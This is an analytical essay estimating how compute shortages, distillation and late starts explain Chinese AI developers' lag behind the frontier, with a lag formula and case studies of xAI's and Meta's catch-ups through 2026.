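A student learns most about the kinds of task that appear in its training data. A developer that wants good published scores therefore has a reason to ask the teacher questions like those in the benchmarks. The student may then do much worse when a customer asks for something unusual.

Small size adds to the problem because smaller models can store fewer facts. OpenAI's mini models, for example, tend to do worse on questions that depend on recalling facts. An average across benchmarks with many mathematics problems would miss much of this loss.

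Copying can also leave a model weak at long tasks. A student model trained mostly on a teacher's successful work gets little practice in recovering from its own errors. This may not matter in a short exam question, but in a task with hundreds of steps, one early mistake can put the model in a situation that its training data never covered. Reinforcement learning can fix this, but it requires more compute.

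These mechanisms could explain why open-weight models lag further behind on private tests than on public ones, but tuning to public benchmarks could produce the same pattern without any distillation. Anthropic reports that distilled reasoning can improve a model even in subjects the copied exchanges barely cover.

### Where the R&D compute goes

If followers save a lot by copying, they should use a larger share of their R&D compute than leaders do on the final training runs that produce released models. A company at the frontier has to try many ideas to find a few that work, while a company further behind can skip many of those experiments.

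In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated for Epoch AI how much of that spending went to final runs at MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP in each of these two companies' final runs, converted it into chip-hours, and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

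| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax devotes more than twice the share of its R&D budget to final training runs that OpenAI does, as the catch-up theory predicts. A follower with a tenth of OpenAI's R&D budget and MiniMax's spending pattern could spend about 24% as much as OpenAI on final runs, so a tenfold gap in budget would become about a fourfold gap in spending on final runs. With Z.ai's pattern, that gap would still be nearly eightfold.

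However, the MiniMax result depends heavily on Hailuo, the company's family of video models. Without them, its share falls to about 12%. That figure is somewhat too low, because the R&D total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo, but the 90% interval runs from 6.4% to 23.5%, which includes OpenAI's share. Z.ai's figure is also uncertain, because its disclosed spending covers rented compute but not the company's own machines. Counting those could push its share below 12.3%.

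A high share of R&D compute spent on final training runs wouldn't prove that a company was copying. A developer with a small budget may put more of it into the final run because a smaller model would not sell. Nor does Z.ai's low share show that it copied little, because it could have spent the compute it saved by copying on further experiments. The study covers only three companies and its errors are wide, so it can't show whether followers economise on research. It does show that both Chinese companies, like OpenAI, spent most of their R&D compute on something other than final runs, so copying had not removed the need for experiments.

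### Can these gains offset a tenfold shortage?

Epoch AI concludes that copying and skill probably can't close the gap between late starters and the leaders. Invention may favour the leaders, replication helps both sides, and distillation narrows the gap several-fold without eliminating it. Epoch AI admits that the evidence is thin, and it doesn't rule out a breakthrough as large as reasoning models. But that breakthrough, the best recent example, came from OpenAI, which had ample compute.

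The best reply is that Epoch AI compares one follower with one leader, while Chinese developers learn from one another. *How open model ecosystems compound* (Lambert, 2026) starts from the estimate that about 80% of the compute behind a leading model goes into R&D other than the final training run. Chinese companies publish detailed reports and release their models, so one company's experiment can save several others from repeating it. The leaders can read the same reports, but they gain less because they are some months ahead and may already know the results.

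Followers could narrow the compute gap by sharing experiments. Suppose a leader has 100 units of R&D compute and spends 80 on experiments and 20 on its final training run. Five followers have 10 units each and, working alone, would each spend 8 on experiments and 2 on the final run. If they shared everything and never duplicated work, each could cut its experiments to 4 units. Together they would still run 20 units of experiments, more than twice what each could run alone, and each would have 6 units left for its final run. The leader's final run would then use a little over three times as much compute as each follower's, down from ten times. A threefold saving from distillation would remove nearly all of the remaining gap.

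In practice the saving is probably much smaller. Competing companies keep some results to themselves, and a method that works with one developer's data and software may need retesting with another's. Shared research and distillation also spare a follower some of the same experiments, so their savings overlap. The followers in the example put 60% of their R&D compute into final runs, whereas MiniMax put in at most 23% and Z.ai about 12%. Lambert's argument is a good reason to expect Chinese developers to stay closer to the frontier than their individual budgets suggest, but there is little sign in MiniMax's and Z.ai's budgets that sharing has replaced most of their own research.

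## How many months a shortage of compute should cost

A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute can eventually reach their present level, because its compute grows and better methods reduce the amount it needs. The delay depends on the size of the shortage and on how fast effective compute grows. Under reasonable assumptions, a tenfold shortage could cause a delay of anywhere from about five months to more than two years, depending on which assumptions fit the followers.

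### From a compute ratio to a lag

Suppose the leader's training compute grows *g*-fold a year, and better methods make everyone's compute *a* times as efficient each year. The leader's effective compute then grows by a factor of *g* × *a* a year. A follower has 1/*R* of the leader's training compute but uses it *e* times as efficiently, so it has *e*/*R* of the leader's effective compute. If *R* is 10 and *e* is 2, the follower has a fifth.

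The follower catches up with an old frontier model when its effective compute equals what the leader had at the time. In a lag of L months, the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of (g × a)^(L/12), and this factor has to equal the shortage, R/e. Solving for L gives the first part of the formula:

lag in months = 12 × ln(R/e) / ln(g × a) + d

The last term, d, is pure delay: the months the follower would lose even with the leader's compute and efficiency. It could include the time a newcomer needs to learn from its first training runs, or the roughly three months it takes to train a model with a rival's new method.

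The formula doesn't depend on the exact relation between compute and test scores. It only requires that more effective compute makes a better model, and that R, e and the two growth rates stay constant. The table assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, with no pure delay.

| Leader's compute relative to the follower's (R) | Follower's relative efficiency (e) | Lag in months |
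|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 10.2 |
| 16 | 1 | 12.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 20.4 |
| 10 | 4 | 4.1 |

Each tenfold increase in the shortage adds ten months, so a leader that gave up half its compute would lose only three months of its lead over a follower. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses this reasoning to argue that American developers could give up a large share of their compute and lose less of their lead than people expect.

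The fivefold growth rate is an assumption, and a slower rate lengthens the lag. If training compute grew only 2.2-fold a year, as OpenAI's total stock of compute did in 2025, a tenfold shortage would put a developer almost 15 months behind.

### Which compute to compare

The value of R depends on whether we count the compute each country produces or the compute it can access. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the US produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but has access to only about ten times as much. China makes up much of the difference with approved imports, smuggled chips, chips from foreign factories and rented data centres abroad. On the table's assumptions, the production figures imply a lag of 17 to 20 months, about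 twice what the access figure implies.

National totals can also mislead, because individual companies train the models. Suppose the United States had ten times China's compute but twice as many developers, and each country's compute was split equally among its developers. Each American developer would then have only five times as much compute as a Chinese rival, and the expected lag would be seven months instead of ten. The shortage can also be worse for a single company than for its country. Epoch AI's figures show that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, so at least one of the two had less than a twentieth of Anthropic's compute budget. A twentyfold shortage implies a lag of 13 months.

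A delay in getting compute is also longer than the delay in capability it causes. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* examines a November 2026 American rule that restricts Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres. In its model, the estimated delay in Chinese developers reaching a given amount of compute grows, by the end of 2028, by a little over a month for every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule actually stops.

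A delay in compute causes a shorter lag in capability, because efficiency keeps improving during the delay. If the follower's compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year and efficiency improves threefold, each month of compute delay adds ln 5 / ln 15, or about 0.6 months, to the capability lag. A six-month compute delay would then add about three and a half months.

### One lag fits several explanations

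Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. With fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency, very different combinations of a compute shortage and a late start can produce that lag.

| Explanation | Shortage of effective compute (R/e) | Pure delay (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Lateness alone | None | 7 months |
| Mostly lateness | 1.6-fold | 5 months |
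| Mostly scarce compute | 2.5-fold | 3 months |
| Scarce compute alone | 4.9-fold | None |

Even the last row doesn't show how much compute the follower has. With a 4.9-fold shortage of effective compute, the follower could have 4.9 times less compute than the leader and use it equally well, 10 times less and use it twice as efficiently, or 16 times less and use it 3.3 times as efficiently.

For example, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* attributes the American lead to compute, but its scenario puts China only three to six months behind through 2028. At the same growth rates, that lag corresponds to a two- to fourfold shortage of effective compute. In the scenario, China also steals American research secrets and finished models, so a much larger shortage of chips could produce the same lag.

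### What happens when the frontier speeds up

A change in the frontier's speed can distinguish a follower that is short of compute from one that only started late. If the frontier gains 6 ECI points a year, a follower seven months behind trails by 3.5 points. The frontier might then speed up to 14 points a year, roughly the rate Epoch AI measured after reasoning models arrived in 2024.

| Cause of the lag | Lag before | Lag after | Gap before | Gap after |
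|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce compute | 7 months | 3 months | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Pure delay | 7 months | 7 months | 3.5 points | 8.2 points |

A follower that trails because it has less compute stays the same number of points behind only if it can use the new methods too. If it trails only because it started later, it speeds up seven months after the leader, and the gap in points more than doubles in the meantime.

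The record since 2024 falls between the two predictions. DeepSeek-V2, the best Chinese model before the speed-up, was 3.0 points behind the frontier. The four later models on Epoch AI's index that were China's best at release trailed by an average of 5.0 points and a little over four months. If scarce compute were the only cause, the gap would have stayed at 3.0 points and the lag would have fallen to under three months.

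The later gap we would expect from a pure delay depends on how we measure DeepSeek-V2's lag. Its actual lag of 14 months would have become a gap of 16 points, which clearly didn't happen. But that lag was unusually long because the frontier had barely moved for a year. At the average rate of progress at the time, DeepSeek-V2's 3.0-point gap was equivalent to a lag of six months, and a pure delay of six months would have produced a later gap of seven points.

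If the earlier lag was six months, solving for both causes gives about three months of pure delay, plus a shortage of compute that added another three months before the speed-up and just over one month afterwards. One early model is too little evidence for a precise split, and Chinese developers also gained experience over the period, which would have shortened any pure delay. Still, the result is evidence against explaining the whole lag with a fixed delay.

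The same arithmetic shows why forecasts based on months alone can mislead. In NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the technology executive Srinivas Padmanabhuni says that what used to take ten months now takes four, and predicts that the gap will soon disappear. Faster progress at the frontier could account for much of that fall, and further acceleration would shorten the lag again but never eliminate it.

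We may soon be able to apply the test again. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's own measurements suggest faster progress since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. If the leaders do speed up and keep secret the methods that made this possible, followers' relative efficiency will fall, and their lag may not shrink even if compute is its main cause.

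Cutting a follower's compute is another way to test the explanations, because a lag caused only by starting late wouldn't change. Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, quotes a person familiar with Moonshot's operations who expects the time between the company's major releases to grow from about six months to more than a year if it loses all its overseas compute. However, American developers tightened their defences against distillation in the same autumn, so a longer lag in 2027 could come from less compute or from less copying.

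Timing may help to separate the effects of the defences from those of losing rented compute. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that the defences should affect intermediate releases sooner, because those releases depend on post-training. He expects the loss of rented compute to matter most for the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

### If the follower's compute grows more slowly

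A follower whose compute doesn't grow at all can improve only through better methods. To match today's frontier, it has to wait until efficiency has risen R-fold:

wait in months = 12 × ln R / ln a

With a tenfold shortage and efficiency improving threefold a year, a follower whose compute stays fixed needs 25 months to catch up to the leader's current level, compared with 10 months if its spending grows as fast as the leader's. The fixed follower's lag also keeps growing because the leader continues to advance. If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year, the shortage will be fiftyfold next year, and the follower will match next year's frontier almost 43 months after the leader reaches it.

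Chinese developers are probably between these extremes. The Institute for Progress expects China's access to AI compute to grow 1.9-fold, from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100 chips to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

If a follower's compute grows by a factor of f each year, it must wait 12 × ln R / ln(f × a) months to match today's frontier. With f = 1.9 and a = 3, a tenfold shortage (R = 10) means a wait of about 16 months. A developer can increase the compute in its largest training run by more than 1.9 times a year if it gives that run a growing share of its chips, but only for a while.

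### How fast efficiency improves for a follower

The value of *a* is hard to pin down because researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean two different things. It can mean how much a leader's next model would gain from better methods, or how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. The second rate is the one that matters for a follower. It can be faster, because a follower already knows that the capability is possible and may have a stronger model to copy.

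A 2024 study by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others found that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. Their data cover 2012 to 2023 and leave out post-training, which has since become far more important. American developers now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

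In their later work on the capability scale behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues compared released models, whose scores also reflect post-training. They found faster progress than earlier studies had, but considered their results broadly consistent with those studies.

A more direct analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 produced much higher figures. It used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and an index from Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. For each level on the index, the analyst selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to estimate how fast this minimum fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average that gave more weight to levels the analyst trusted more was 57-fold.

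The higher figure depends heavily on one level. At 45 points on the index, a line fitted to less than seven months of data implies that the compute needed fell 30,000-fold a year. Leaving that level out lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold. Removing Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which critics say were inefficient and made later models look good, lowers the average only to 44-fold and leaves the median at 16-fold.

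Several other problems could make the measured fall too steep:

- Developers may have tuned the later models more closely to benchmarks.
- Many later models use more compute when they answer, which the training total doesn't include.
- The totals for distilled models leave out the compute used to train their teachers.
- Some closed models have no reliable compute estimate. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute, in which case the later fall was smaller than it looks.

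The third problem matters less here because a follower that distils someone else's model doesn't have to train the teacher. Distillation therefore saves the follower compute, even if that saving is little evidence of progress in methods.

The analyst forecast a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold. A critic of the method made a similar forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65 in September 2025 with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the critic expected some model to match that score within a year with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, almost 13 times less. The critic thought this measure would overstate true catch-up progress but agreed that threefold was too low.

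The next table gives the consequences for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (a) | Wait if the follower's compute is fixed | Lag if both developers' compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 10 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 7 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 6 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 5 months |

The dispute matters most for followers that can't get more chips. Their wait is a year and a half shorter under the highest estimate than under the lowest, while the lag of a follower that keeps buying chips is only about five months shorter.

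Tenfold is a reasonable working value for followers. Threefold leaves out most of post-training, and 60-fold depends too much on a few unusual results. With the tenfold value, a tenfold shortage of compute predicts the average lag of seven months without assuming any pure delay or special skill. This gives the scale explanation some support, but R and g are uncertain enough that the exact match could be luck.

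A high value of a also changes the meaning of e. Estimates based on released models already include what developers typically save by distilling and copying, so combining such an estimate with a large e for distillation would count the same saving twice.

### An estimate of 13 months without distillation

The best-known calculation of this kind also comes from the Institute for Progress. As ChinaTalk describes it, the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute then estimates that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation. Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026) adds that the calculation uses the ECI.

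The first step agrees well with the formula, which gives a lag of 12.3 months for a 16-fold shortage of compute when compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold a year. Half that lag corresponds to a fourfold shortage (the square root of 16), so recovering half the lag is equivalent to a fourfold gain in efficiency. That fits Epoch AI's tentative view that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold.

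The second step is less well supported. ChinaTalk reports that the institute based it partly on DeepSeek's R1 experiments, whose results in mathematics and science may overstate the benefit to general ability.

The choice of a, the yearly gain in efficiency, also affects how much distillation seems to explain. If the gain is tenfold, a 16-fold shortage of compute should put a developer 8.5 months behind, only two months more than the observed lag of about 6.5 months. Distillation could explain more than those two months, because the tenfold figure already includes much of its effect.

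The Institute for Progress's August report links a roughly tenfold advantage in compute to a lead of about eight months, and cites an American industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven more. Together, these figures imply that a developer with a tenfold shortage would trail by about 15 months without distillation, two months more than the later analysis gives for a 16-fold shortage. The companies behind the industry estimate also have a commercial interest in a high figure.

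Saif Khan, who co-wrote the August report, told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. His view is close to the institute's, but it is hardly independent support for it.

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers gain more than 6.5 months from following the leaders, because they benefit in other ways too. For example, a follower can wait a few months and buy the same training environments and datasets for much less. These savings raise e in the formula, as distillation does.

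If the institute is right, a complete end to distillation would roughly double the Chinese lag, from six or seven months to 13. Anthropic believes its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Distillers also keep the data they have already collected, so even a permanent cut would take time to have its full effect.

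## Developers with ample compute: xAI and Meta

xAI and Meta have both trailed the frontier at times when they had far more chips than most of their competitors. xAI started late and bought compute very quickly. Meta started early, fell behind in 2025 and rebuilt its AI team. If compute alone decided a developer's position, neither should have been far behind. If a late start were a lasting handicap, xAI should never have caught up.

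### Who has the world's AI compute

The table shows how much compute five leading developers had at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It gives compute in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed.

| Developer | Owned by the parent company | Available to the AI lab |
|---|---|---|
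| Google DeepMind | About 5 million | Probably just under half of Google's total |
| OpenAI | Mostly rents | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | Mostly rents | Probably over 1 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.3 million | Perhaps half of Meta's total |
| xAI | Mostly uses its own data centres | 600,000–700,000 |

Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, and perhaps 16 million of these were running. Epoch AI thinks the five developers together used less than half of those running. The rest probably went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, and AI for fields such as video, biology and robotics.

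Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's AI compute, but much of it wasn't used to develop their own AI models. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that Meta used about half of its compute to choose the posts and advertisements people see. So although Google owned about three times as much compute as OpenAI rented, Epoch AI isn't sure that Google DeepMind had more available than OpenAI did.

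More compute didn't guarantee better models either. According to an internal OpenAI memo, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, compared with OpenAI's 1.9. Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's. Six months later, Anthropic had the best released model on the ECI. It was adding compute quickly in those months, so the comparison is imperfect, but having moderately less compute didn't stop Anthropic from taking the lead.

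### How xAI first reached the frontier

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the company published its first large model, Grok-1, that November. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's next model, Grok-2, took about 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP to train, compared with 3.8 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

For Grok 3, xAI wanted a much larger training run. It first tried to work with Oracle's cloud business, then bought its own chips because that was faster. It built the Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days. Epoch AI believes Colossus was the largest AI supercomputer in the world at the time. The hardware for its second phase alone cost nearly $10 billion.

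xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, when the company was less than two years old. Training it took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 15 times as much as Grok-2, and was the largest publicly known training run at the time. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 FLOP.

Grok 3 was a good model, and it performed at the frontier in xAI's own tests. But DeepSeek's R1, released a month earlier, was only about a month behind the frontier and used an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok 3 used over 100 times as much, which helps explain why Epoch AI suspects that xAI uses its compute inefficiently.

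Grok 3's inefficiency relative to the American leaders is harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released the same month, with 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a seventh of Grok 3's total. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, an equally efficient developer with seven times the compute should be almost nine months ahead, but xAI was level at best.

But the GPT-4.5 figure is one of Epoch AI's "low-precision" estimates, some of which Epoch derived from benchmark scores. An estimate derived that way assumes normal efficiency, so it can't be used to test how efficiently a developer used its compute. If GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is plausible for the hardware of the time, the two companies used nearly the same amount of compute.

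Grok 4 followed in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it cost $490 million and took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to about 100 days on 100,000 H100s. These estimates depend on vague public statements by xAI and assumptions about how far it scaled up from Grok 3. xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning as before, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*.

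Grok 4 was one month behind the frontier on the ECI trend line. Lambert (2025), in *xAI's Grok 4*, put it in the same class as OpenAI's o3, which had come out three months earlier, even though Grok 4 led on several benchmarks. By these estimates, xAI had come within one to three months of the frontier, after starting with no models two years before.

### Why xAI may have wasted compute

Inexperience is the obvious explanation for low efficiency. A new team makes more mistakes in choosing data and settings, and each mistake wastes more compute in a very large run. If so, xAI's late start still put it at a disadvantage, through wasted compute rather than lost time.

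Hardware could also have been responsible. A training run as large as Grok 3's works best with a very large model, and in early 2025 few companies had enough of the newer Nvidia racks that run such models cheaply. xAI may have chosen a smaller model and trained it for longer than ideal. Reinforcement learning also tends to use chips less fully than pretraining, so the extra compute behind Grok 4 probably achieved less than the same number of chip-hours would have in pretraining.

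A third possibility is that xAI had plenty of training compute but not much R&D compute. At the end of 2024, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s, roughly four times as many as Colossus had when it opened. xAI could put nearly all of its chips into one very large run, but it couldn't also run as many experiments as OpenAI on how to make that run efficient. If so, xAI's inefficiency resulted from its smaller scale, and Grok 3 is weaker evidence against the scale explanation than it would seem from its record FLOP total.

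There isn't enough public information to tell how much each of the three contributes. Later results could help distinguish them, because inexperience should fade within a few training runs, whereas a shortage of R&D compute should last until the company catches up in total compute.

### xAI's slump and recovery in 2026

xAI didn't stay near the frontier for long. In early 2026, Musk merged it into his rocket company, SpaceX (the combined AI business is now called SpaceXAI), and senior staff were leaving. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay from the second quarter of the year, describes xAI as such a minor competitor that it couldn't make use of its first data centre.

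xAI had instead agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, over half of what xAI's two Memphis sites contained at the end of 2025. Anthropic also took part of Colossus 2, and Epoch AI reports a price of up to $15 billion a year for the whole deal. By July, xAI was selling $26 billion worth of compute a year to Anthropic and Google, according to Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*. Whatever was holding back xAI's models that spring, it was not a lack of chips.

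xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 38 on the version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in use in July 2026, while the leader, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. xAI then released two much better models in five weeks.

Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July. It scored 54 and has 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). Republic World's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.5 Ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Debut* reports that xAI trained it on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips and put more effort into filtering its data. xAI also had help from Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX had agreed to buy for $60 billion. Musk said the model roughly matched Claude Opus 4.7 in xAI's own assessment, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceXAI Is Closing In On Anthropic's AI Capabilities*. Anthropic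 had already released two stronger models by then.

Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August with a score of 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only Claude Fable 5 at 62 and Claude Opus 5 at 63, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Only about five of the seven points it gained over Grok 4.5 were real improvement, because an update to the index on 6 August had raised scores by about two points. Anthropic had released Fable 5 in June, so the frontier had passed Grok 4.6's score two months earlier.

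The result doesn't seem to come only from tuning to public benchmarks. Grok 4.6 performed about as well as Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a private test of long office tasks, although the Opus 5 models did better. Grok 4.6 was weaker on hard programming problems. It scored 66% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, compared with 73% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 26% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of command-line work, compared with about 34%. These are xAI's own results, as listed in The Free Press Journal's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6 With Focus On Agentic AI*.

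xAI didn't build a new model from nothing in those five weeks. It gave Grok 4.6 a longer additional training run than Grok 4.5 had received, used Grok 4.5 to produce examples for it, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks such as web development and computer-aided design. The larger jump, from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, came with a bigger model, newer chips, cleaner data and outside expertise all at once. We therefore can't credit it to compute alone, or to any other single change.

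The autumn rankings don't support Musk's August prediction, reported by Axios, that Grok 4.7 would arrive within about a month and "exceed all current models". When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index on 27 October, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five places, with a top score of 58. Google was next with 50, so the best xAI model in the ranking was at least eight points behind the leader.

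### Meta's collapse and rebuilding

Meta had been training large language models since 2022, and in July 2024 its Llama 3.1-405B briefly matched the best closed model. Llama 4, released in April 2025, fell well short of expectations. At the end of 2025, Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented, so the company as a whole was hardly short of chips.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by replacing much of the team. Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data-labelling company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new organisation called Meta Superintelligence Labs. It offered some researchers pay worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and by the end of June 2025 it had reportedly hired at least 14 from competitors, most of them from OpenAI.

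Its first model, Muse Spark, came out nine months later, in April 2026. It did well on some health and image benchmarks but was weak at coding and agent tasks, according to *Life After Llama*. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave it 52 points, behind only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. But Kan and colleagues point out that it trailed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 on most benchmarks, even though the companies behind those models had much less compute. However, Muse Spark may simply have been a small model.

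Meta then improved quickly. Muse Spark scored 52 on the index in April, and 43 on the harder version in use by July. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) reports a score of 51 for the updated model on that harder version. Muse Spark 1.2 reached 54 in August, according to OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*.

In October, Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, and said it had caught up with the frontier. In an interview in The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’*, Zuckerberg credited a large amount of compute and long, rigorous scientific work by the team.

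Independent scores don't support Meta's claim. The table compares Meta's and xAI's 2026 models with the best model on the same version of the index.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Version of the index | Score | Best model's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | July | July | 54 | 60 | 6 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | July | 51 | 60 | 9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | July | 54 | 61 | 7 |
| Grok 4.6 | August | August update | 61 | 63 | 2 |
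| Muse Wonder | October | Late October | 44 | 58 | 14 |

We can't compare the last gap, which looks like a setback, with the others because the October version replaced several tests with harder ones. That change also widened the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader from 3 points to 12. On the new version, Meta's previous model, Muse Spark 1.3, scores 36 (Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 (Max)*), so Muse Wonder improved on it by eight points.

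Muse Wonder's rank is more informative than its point gap. It scored below models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46. Muse Wonder Full came first in one of the nine tests, a knowledge-work benchmark called GDP.pdf, but no Meta model scored above Google's 50 overall. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the top score to 65, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports, leaving Muse Wonder 21 points behind.

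The earlier scores suggest that Meta lagged by roughly three to five months. Muse Spark 1.1 was level with GPT-5.4, which was four to five months old by then. Muse Spark 1.2 was about level with GPT-5.5, which had been released three to four months earlier, in April. A Meta employee told Axios in August that the company still felt behind the leading labs in both its models and its development work.

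### What Meta has to do with its chips

Meta expects to spend up to $145 billion in 2026, according to Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*. Kan and colleagues project that Meta will have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of the year. Part of that compute will still go to advertising and recommendations. Counting only the sites they assign to Meta's new lab, they expect the lab's training compute to be comparable to OpenAI's and Anthropic's through 2027.

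Making so many chips work together takes a good deal of engineering. Meta is building five sites of more than a gigawatt each, and the first, Prometheus in Ohio, was partly running by July 2026. Prometheus consists of 27 data centres on six campuses, five of them within 6 kilometres of one another and the sixth 75 to 80 kilometres away.

In ordinary pretraining, all the chips work on one model and must exchange results after each step before continuing. A message takes 1 to 10 microseconds within one of Meta's local networks, but at least 500 microseconds over 100 kilometres of optical fibre because of the speed of light in glass. Waiting that long after every step would leave the chips idle much of the time. Kan and colleagues therefore expect Meta to keep each pretraining run within one region and spread reinforcement learning more widely, since separate groups of chips can attempt practice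 tasks without waiting for one another.

A developer also can't get those practice tasks by buying more chips. A useful task has to resemble real work and be neither too easy nor impossible for the current model. Mechanize, a startup that sells such tasks, expects an engineer paid over $400,000 a year to produce about one good task a week. Meta has assigned about 3,000 engineers to this work full-time. At Mechanize's rate, they would produce about 150,000 tasks in a year of 50 working weeks.

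Meta has also begun recording how its employees use their computers. The recordings show what people do in their jobs and what the finished work looks like, which makes it easier to write realistic tasks and ways to check the answers. Kan and colleagues consider this an underrated advantage. Few AI startups employ enough lawyers, marketers and finance staff to do the same.

All this takes time to affect a released model. Kan and colleagues are optimistic about Meta, but in July they didn't expect it to match Anthropic or OpenAI before the end of 2026 even if things went well.

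### How long the catch-ups took

| Developer | Starting point | Closest approach to the frontier | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | First large model, November 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025, one to three months behind | 20 months |
| xAI | Slump of spring 2026 | Grok 4.6, August 2026, about two months behind | About 3 months |
| Meta | New lab, about July 2025 | Muse Spark 1.2, August 2026, three to four months behind | 13 months |

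The second row makes recovery look easier than it was. xAI must have begun work on Grok 4.5 before the second-quarter essay dismissing the company appeared, and it already had data centres, trained staff and several earlier models. Still, the row shows that a bad six months need not be permanent. According to the same essay, there was no obvious reason to believe that Meta would ever produce a cutting-edge general model, but by August Meta was only a few months behind.

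xAI is the best evidence that a late start is not a lasting barrier. It came close to the frontier within two years of its founding, fell back, and did it again. Its founding date was the same throughout, so lateness can't explain the slump. Compute could explain the first rise, because Colossus made Grok 3 possible, but it doesn't explain the slump either, when xAI had more chips than it could use.

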